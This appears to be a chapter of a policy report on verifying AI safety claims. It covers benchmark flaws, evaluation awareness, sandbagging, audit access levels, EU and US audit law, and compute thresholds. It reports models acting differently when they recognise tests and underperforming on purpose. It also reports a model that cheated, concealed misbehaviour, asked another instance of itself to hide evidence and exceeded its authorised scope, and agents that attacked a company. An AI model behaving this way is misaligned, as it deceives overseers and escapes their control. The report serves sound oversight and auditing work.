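*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of the seven, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Marking that rejects correct solutions has the opposite effect and lowers the highest score a model can legitimately reach. If 5% of the airline tasks had that fault, all legitimate scores would fall between 38% and 95%. A model at 94% would be near the top of that range, and a score of 98% would give the regulator reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers.

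Caban also argues that errors compound across the tasks, the simulated users and the judge. If those stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, 42% remains. Caban presents this formula as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not quantify the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined. The formula is a good reason to ask about all three stages, but regulators can't yet use it to calculate a pass mark.

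### Models that recognise a test

A test that is hard enough for a model can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The project included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it closed questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a real task done or to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Because a question that works well on one model can fail on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, using the combination that worked best on a fifth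 of the transcripts.

The main result is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly drawn evaluation transcript a higher score than a randomly drawn real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest.

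A regulator could ask developers to report this detection accuracy beside their safety results, as Li and colleagues recommend, but would need to interpret it carefully because scores depend on the questions asked and the transcripts used. The best and worst models differed by 0.13, and a poorly chosen set of questions could lower a score by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 rated transcripts from two benchmarks at 0.05 or less when asked about the motive behind the exchange, and above 0.89 when asked where the exchange came from. Which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

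A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the result only if the model acts on that awareness in a way that bears on the safety claim. The health ministry's 500 questions about medicines lose little of their value if the model recognises them and does its best, because it still has to know the answers. The dummy records system is more vulnerable, since the model might leave patients' files alone only when it detects a test. Li and colleagues point out that a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model behaves badly in a simulation because nothing there has consequences.

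Testers can also catch a model that recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose a model opens forbidden files whenever it believes a situation is real, and it recognises four tests out of five. In 20 independent test scenarios, it would mistake about four for real situations, and the chance that it opens the files at least once is 99%. A model that was more cautious about judging a situation to be real would pass more tests, but it would also miss more real opportunities to open the files.

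Experiments on smaller models show that a model's recognition of a test can be only loosely connected to its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models whose weights anyone can download, and 24 of them recognised evaluations better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this ability came from recognising the format of the prompts. On a set of prompts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

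The team then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests under different framings. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to about 13% when the team told the models that a grader would assess the answer, as expected if models behave better under test. But it fell even further, to about 12%, when the team stressed that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. An automatic keyword count detected only one significant effect, while a language model acting as judge detected 21.

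Nayan and colleagues also found that they could change some models' behaviour by altering the internal signal that separates tests from real use. Only one of 15 correlations between their measures of detecting a test, behaving differently and controlling the difference was statistically significant. In that one, models better at spotting tests were less resistant to changes of framing. The study covered only a few dozen models, which is too few to rule out the other links, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. The result is still a reason not to rely on a single awareness score to measure the whole problem.

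A more direct indicator is what Nayan and colleagues call the safety validity gap, the difference between a model's scores on the same safety measure in two matched settings, one of which looks more like a test. A gap of zero could mean that being tested doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it could also mean that the model recognised both settings as artificial. The comparison therefore depends on how realistic the less test-like setting is.

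Testers are getting better at making tests realistic. The UK AI Security Institute built software that imitates a developer's internal research environment, and models couldn't reliably tell real tasks run through it from the original records of real use. But they could still to some extent recognise the scenarios written to test safety. These scenarios most need to look real, because they give models a chance to misbehave. The institute found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, and described this as encouraging initial evidence with important limitations.

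In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that ordinary safety tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real conversations, Business Standard reports. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, and each question looks harmless in isolation. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also wants developers to separate tests that observe behaviour from tests that establish its cause. Evaluation awareness needs tests of cause, because a high detection score doesn't show that detecting the test changed the model's behaviour.

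### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or by its developer. A developer has a motive to sandbag whenever a high score triggers legal duties, and it can do so without changing the model, for instance by stopping the test at a small token budget. A rule that specifies the elicitation effort can prevent some of this. Sandbagging by the model is harder to detect, because a model that hides an ability well produces the same null result as one that lacks it.

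METR looked for strategic underperformance in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge this unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. However, the checklist relies on OpenAI answering truthfully, and the review can find only what the model writes down.

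Models can now do a good deal without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the longest tasks the model can complete this way at roughly eight minutes to an hour of human time, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra was near the limit of what the test suite could measure. Tests that are too easy therefore also make it harder to tell how much a model could do without a tester seeing it in the written reasoning.

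Testers can check how well they notice hidden behaviour by planting it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model carried out tasks while another reviewed its actions and flagged any sign that it was also pursuing something else. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A regulator that accepted a detection rate measured on last year's model would therefore risk relying on a figure that may not hold for newer models.

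### The chance of catching a misaligned model

The most important number for an alignment test is the chance that it would detect misalignment when a model is misaligned. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this assessment reliability. It is Kaur's *q*<sub>1</sub>, the chance of finding harm in a bad model, applied to misalignment and to the whole assessment.

This chance is the assessment's reliability, *R*. If a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion and false alarms are negligible, then by Kaur's formula a clean assessment with an *R* of 95% cuts the suspicion to about 0.6%. With an *R* of 50% the suspicion falls to 5.3%, and with 20% it falls only slightly, to 8.2%, though the published report could read the same in all three cases.

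Testers usually estimate *R* with positive controls, hiding models with known faults among sound ones and counting how many the assessors catch. The estimate is imprecise when few faulty models are planted, so a team that caught 19 out of 20 could still have a true detection rate of about 75%. A larger worry is that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arose in training, especially if the planted models have not learned to avoid detection. The estimate would then measure only how well assessors find the kinds of faults that people thought to plant.

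*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that researchers cannot directly measure whether a powerful system is safe, because it would be dangerous to give the system a chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They must instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and models with planted faults, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. The paper argues that they could badly misjudge this and produce a convincing but false safety case, even if no model was trying to deceive them.

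Handing that judgement to AI systems would not yet help much. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Business Standard reports that the model tested on Anthropic's benchmark for judging safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time.

Developers can rely less on *R* if they offer other reasons for confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this in its argument about sabotage, which makes a separate claim before it turns to the alignment assessment. That claim is based on experience with earlier models and on the incentives that training creates. If those reasons justify a lower initial suspicion, a mediocre assessment does not need to provide as much evidence. The reasons also need checking, because a new training method could make the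 experience with earlier models irrelevant.

### When a good result is ambiguous

A low score on a test of concealment can mean that the model does not conceal things, or that it concealed them during the test. *EvalDetectBench* depends on models answering honestly when asked whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, but they acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested the assumption of honesty. A model with a reason to hide its awareness could get a reassuringly low score by giving wrong answers.

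The same problem affects the argument that a model is too weak to deceive its testers. The argument rests on a capability evaluation, which a model able to deceive its testers could fail on purpose. It is strongest when the model is far less capable than deception would require, and when its limitations show up in many unrelated tasks and fit the trend from earlier models.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. In its report on the model, METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported already included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence.

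METR's reasoning is consistent, even if it can sound as though no result would satisfy it. Visible faults are evidence about the monitoring as well as the model. Like a fault planted to test the monitoring, Sol's misbehaviour showed that it could catch at least the clumsy kind. A later model with a clean record provides no such check, and its record could mean either that training removed the faults or that it removed only the signs of them.

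After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Sol's result shows that the test can catch a model that oversteps, which makes Astra's 0% more informative. But the test can't show whether Astra would overstep when it doesn't think it is being tested.

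Better prompts alone are unlikely to resolve the ambiguity, because the testers see only the model's own answers, which it may adapt to the test. Records of the model's training and of its behaviour over thousands of hours of internal use depend less on how it behaves during one assessment. METR considers it impossible for a traditional pre-release evaluation to show that a model hasn't merely become better at evading monitoring. It says that showing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

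## What an outside examiner can verify

How much an outside examiner can verify depends on the access level, meaning how much of the system the examiner may inspect. The health ministry's testers might only be able to send the model questions and read its replies. With more access, they could read the developer's test reports, record what happens inside the model as it answers, or take a full copy and retrain it.

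*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes five levels, following a taxonomy by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The last column of the table applies these levels to the ministry's model.

| Access level | What the examiner sees | A claim this access could support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies to the examiner's own inputs | The model answers nine in ten medicine questions correctly |
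| Documentation | Also test reports, design descriptions and summaries of the training data | The developer's recorded tests covered the ministry's uses |
| Partial internals | Also some internal activity or logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A known internal sign of deception did not appear in the test scenarios |
| Full internals | Also the model's weights (the numbers set in training), training data and training process | Further training on chemistry did not bring out a nerve-agent recipe |
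| State-embedded | Whatever officials can demand under a statute | Depends on what they demand and can analyse |

The order is rough, because state-embedded access describes where the examiner's authority comes from. An official who can demand a model's weights will learn little from them without specialists to study them. Documentation is also only as good as the developer's record-keeping. The lowest level is enough for many claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that outputs can show that a capability is present, or that a model treats two groups of patients alike on a specified test, but they think claims about the absence of deception or hidden objectives need internal access.

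Even simple tests of outputs can go wrong in ways that a reader of the final report can't see. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) altered the questions in safety benchmarks to check whether scores changed only when they should. For two of the five benchmarks, the new scoring program received the original text in place of one alteration, so the scores stayed the same and would have looked like evidence that the benchmarks were robust. While repairing this fault, the team introduced another that also produced changes of exactly zero, and they noticed it only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. An examiner who received only the final scores could not have found either fault. The study covered just two small models, so it can't show how common such faults are.

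### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu are mainly concerned that laws assume more checking than outsiders can do. For each law or guideline *i*, they compare the access level that its accepted evidence assumes (*A*<sub>*i*</sub>) with the level that independent examiners can actually obtain (*V*<sub>*i*</sub>). The audit gap is how far *V*<sub>*i*</sub> falls below *A*<sub>*i*</sub>. They rate a law or guideline green if *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is at least as high as *A*<sub>*i*</sub>. They rate it amber if examiners fall short but could close the gap if developers gave them more access under contract and in secure computing environments, and red if the tools examiners now use at scale could not close it.

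To set *V*<sub>*i*</sub>, they took the highest access that four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. They then coded 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary guidelines, a vetoed bill and the developers' own safety frameworks. They rated 16 amber, three red, and one part green and part amber. They did not rate the remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution.

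Singapore's AI Verify is a testing toolkit and questionnaire for organisations that deploy AI. It tests narrow claims, such as whether a model's behaviour stays stable on specified inputs, and an outside examiner with ordinary access can rerun the tests. It does not measure hidden objectives or deception.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which sets duties for providers of systemic-risk models, is rated amber. California's SB 53 is rated red. It requires developers to publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, but no outsider has to check the assessment. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party review, but the governor vetoed it.

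The paper calls the result fragile assurance. A safety claim can be true and still be fragile. It is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what testers observed to what the developer claims. Suppose the developer tells the ministry that its model never opens files it doesn't need. The claim is fragile if the developer keeps the test logs to itself, because nobody else can repeat the check. It is also fragile if the developer shares the logs and they show that the model recognised every scenario as a test, because good behaviour in recognised tests is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

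The colour ratings deserve less weight than the definition. SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber, although both have the same code for accepted evidence (outputs plus documentation). Seth and Sankarapu explain in an appendix that SB 53 depends on claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that outputs and documents can't verify. Here they compare the examiners' access with what verifying the claims would require, but their definition compares it with what the accepted evidence assumes. If they rated Article 55 the same way as SB 53, it might well be red too.

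SB 53 also probably does not require developers to claim that hidden objectives are absent. The paper itself describes the explicit duty as describing a risk assessment, and the claim about hidden objectives as an "implicit technical assumption" that Seth and Sankarapu read into the law. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that its tests were inconclusive. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators in other fields often require a sound process when nobody can verify the outcome.

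The paper also has smaller problems. It checks only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text, and it refers to four red ratings when its table has three. It also says SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. To test its coding, the paper changes five debatable amber ratings and finds that no instrument becomes fully verifiable. But it keeps the premise that verifying a claim of absence requires internal access, so the test was very unlikely to give a different result.

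### Two models with the same test record

Suppose there are two versions of the ministry's model. The first would not send patients' data to an outsider even if it could. The second would, but never tries to while it is being tested. Every test transcript from the second version could also have come from the first, so an examiner who sees only transcripts can't tell which version produced them.

In Kaur's terms, *q*<sub>1</sub> then equals *q*<sub>0</sub>, and a clean result doesn't change the odds, however long the test. But this requires perfect concealment, since enough independent tests would probably expose a model that occasionally slipped up. A clean record therefore helps to rule out a deceiver that makes mistakes but not a perfect one, and the examiner can't tell from the record which kind they are facing. The title's "cannot verify" is right if verifying means proving that a trait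 is absent, but tests of outputs can still provide some evidence about hidden traits.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their position to the most serious claims and name results that would change their minds. One is that existing evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Another is that methods that do look inside prove, when tried, no better than good output tests at telling well-behaved models from models that deceive in sophisticated ways.

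### What looking inside adds

The best-known internal method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect traits such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

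Those numbers are impressive, but if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate would still give an examiner about ten false alarms for every deception caught. The figures also describe individual responses, which is not enough for a regulator assessing the model, because a model that behaves well throughout a test may never produce a deceptive response for the probe to catch.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a second study, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams searched a model for an objective its makers had hidden in it. Teams with interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team denied access to the data. By Seth and Sankarapu's account, the teams differed in both tools and data, so the result supports giving examiners deeper access more clearly than it supports any particular tool.

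Both studies required access that current laws don't give independent examiners. The researchers worked with the models' weights and internal activity, and the probe work also needed labelled examples held back for testing. An equally skilled examiner who could only send questions to the ministry's model could not have run either study.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that deeper access would still not settle the most serious claims. Models can represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A probe may therefore detect a pattern that accompanies deception without identifying what causes the deception. Developers could also train a model to produce good probe results. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one fragile form of assurance, based on outputs,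 with another based on internals.

Their answer is a voluntary pilot in which an examiner tries to reproduce three kinds of evidence for one claim:

- a probe that reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples it has not seen
- activation patching, which replaces activity in one part of the model with activity from a different input to see whether that part affects the behaviour
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the relevant structure appeared during that training

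The examiner would have a fixed computing budget and would work inside a secure computing environment so that the model's weights never left it. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, and the examiner would publish the result even if they could not reproduce the evidence.

The pilot's example claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. This is a sensible place to start, but it is much easier to verify than the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because examiners can observe refusals. Seth and Sankarapu think that today's secure environments can handle probes and small-scale patching on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on those above 405 billion. They want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims when the evidence can't be reproduced at the required level.

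### Assurance levels for frontier audits

Auditors in other industries already tell readers how much confidence to place in a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for developers of the most capable models, with four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss |
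|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment by the company |
| 2, moderate | Months or more; partial internals, safety cases and staff interviews | The company's capability tests can be reproduced, and it followed its own release rule | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
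| 3, high | Several years; full internals and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

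Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they judged level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible at the time. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

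In the example conclusions, the auditor reports on what the model did in tests at level 1, and mainly on what the company did at the other three levels. Much of the added assurance is valuable protection against a dishonest company, which could otherwise show the auditor a safer model than the one it sells. But a company can be honest about a model it doesn't understand. The ministry could receive a level 4 report confirming every training run and log, and still not know whether the model would misuse patients' files outside a test.

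More access helps auditors examine the model itself. At level 2, they use its internals to look for sandbagging, and at level 3 they do extensive interpretability research. Brundage and colleagues still list unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at level 3. An assurance level therefore describes how thoroughly auditors looked, but it can't guarantee that the available methods could answer the question.

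Under their proposal, if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The auditor must also record exclusions, limits and reservations in the report. If the company hands over everything and the evidence still doesn't settle the claim, the auditor can state a reservation, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the company may then release the model.

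Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those change. The ministry would therefore need a new assessment if the developer replaced the model behind its service.

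### What examiners can demand by law

The European Commission has the strongest powers to examine a model directly. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do this to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that withholds access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

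Seth and Sankarapu's estimate of what examiners can obtain predates these enforcement powers. The powers could narrow the audit gap for Article 55, but how much depends on what the Commission requests, since source code alone would not reveal what a model learned in training.

Article 92 contains no rule for inconclusive evaluations. Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A test that finds no problem but provides little evidence of safety might not meet that condition. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, but the article doesn't specify whether an unresolved safety claim is reason enough.

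Among US states, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York law, and lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

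The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to test the model or inspect its weights, though an auditor might argue that some of this access is reasonably necessary. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

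The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reviews its safeguards before release. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains material deviations, assesses internal controls, and describes the methods and information used. A developer could comply fully even if its tests can't show whether its model is dangerous. If its framework permitted release after an inconclusive test, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework.

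The Act leaves the treatment of inconclusive evidence to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An Illinois auditor who found too little evidence of compliance could do the same. This practice would be harder to apply to a claim about a model's safety because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, frontier AI has no agreed criteria for how much evidence is enough. A columnist in The Korea Times (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that the Act doesn't settle who will perform these audits.

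Another provision of the Act, which applies more directly to safety claims, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company might breach this rule if it announced that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon because a few hundred test prompts had produced no dangerous answers. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the outcome would largely depend on whether a court thought it reasonable to treat such results as proof.

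The Act also requires developers to report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to subvert their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. These reports could give officials evidence from ordinary operation, when a model has less reason to act as if it is being tested, but only if the developer notices the deception.

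California chose a voluntary scheme. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the law takes effect on 1 January and provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help to identify safety standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have created a state commission to write minimum and more demanding standards for AI auditors to apply.

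The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Such standards could help the ministry choose an examiner with no stake in the result, but they don't cover what the examiner should conclude when two weeks of competent testing have found nothing and a more capable tester might have found something. McNerney's office lists no rule for that situation among the main elements of SB 813 either, so the working groups may have to write one.

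## Thresholds set on training compute

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide which developers have duties to test, report on and audit their AI models. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in the main American laws. Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into a model, which is at most indirectly related to how dangerous the model is or how well tests can detect that danger.

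### How the EU presumption works

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

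A developer therefore starts with an estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the health ministry's supplier plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the line.

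The developer has to count nearly all the computation that improves the model, including later fine-tuning. If it generates 100 private practice answers and trains the model on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out computation used for evaluations and for experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them. The estimate may be off by 30%, provided it is the developer's best judgement. A reported 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a model above the threshold can be reported as below it.

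*Article 52* requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the training-compute threshold or learning that they will. Developers reserve computing capacity before training, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. The ministry's supplier would have to give notice while its model was still a plan and could not be tested.

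When submitting the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the tier.

Lawyers can disagree about what follows when a model crosses the compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the presumption covers only capabilities, and that to be classified a model must also present systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as classified as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and leave the developer to argue otherwise. This difference could decide who loses a dispute over classification when nobody can show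 whether the model is dangerous. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### What a rebuttal has to prove

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises the developer to add details of the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

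A developer still needs evaluations to show that its model is weak, even though counting training operations seemed to make them unnecessary. Its evidence is low scores, which poor elicitation can also produce, and the developer benefits from low scores. If it gives notice before training, the scores are forecasts, perhaps extrapolated from smaller models. Conversely, if the tests are so easy that the developer's model and the best models all score 98%, the developer can't show that its model is behind.

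Still, a supplier's claim that its model is not among the most advanced is easier to check than most safety claims. The Commission could have the same testers put equal effort into testing the supplier's model and a leading one. If the supplier's model trailed by a wide margin on many hard tasks, the claim would probably be true.

It is much harder to argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The developer would have to rule out several dangers without relying on its safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept mitigations as grounds for leaving the tier. Under Article 52, the Commission rejects arguments that the developer has not sufficiently substantiated, so a model with inconclusive test results stays in the tier. The only consequence is that the developer must meet the tier's duties, and it may still sell the model.

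### The American lines

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in practice. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

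State legislators kept the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> but added tests based on money:

| Rule | Compute line | Added test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the model must be general-purpose | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>; 10<sup>23</sup> for biological sequence data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training compute costs over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
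| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. A developer with combined revenue of $400 million that trained a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have to, however dangerous the model was. The revenue test reasonably considers whether a company can afford to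 comply, but it adds no information about the model beyond what the compute threshold provides.

The RAISE Act originally used a cost test. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training compute cost over $100 million, and companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test exempts larger training runs. If the price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations fell from $120 million to $80 million, a model trained with that much compute would no longer be covered.

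SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over test scores, which developers don't have until there is a model to test. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the compute threshold would require a new law.

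### The case for counting operations

The US and EU thresholds share some practical advantages. Compute is easy to estimate before training and check afterwards, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers can't train a model without it. Training the most advanced models costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The European Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, though it calls that number an imperfect proxy for capability.

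Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer can lower it only by accepting a worse model or finding a more efficient way to train a good one.

Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use training compute as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold. They don't claim that compute measures risk precisely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than capabilities are, and opposes using it to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

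### The case against

Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the rules, argues that the link between compute and danger is too weak to justify using compute even as a filter. It contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight threshold doctors use, which is based on good evidence connecting low weight with harm to infants. In AI, better data, fine-tuning and new designs can make a model more capable without a matching rise in training compute. Cohere's examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

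That example is weaker than it looks, because a model's parameter count alone doesn't determine its training compute. In the Commission's calculations, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, more than the 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> for a model with 3.8 billion, because it trained on about 11 times as many tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much compute. Cohere's argument that methods improve is stronger, since better methods can let a newer model do more with the same number of operations.

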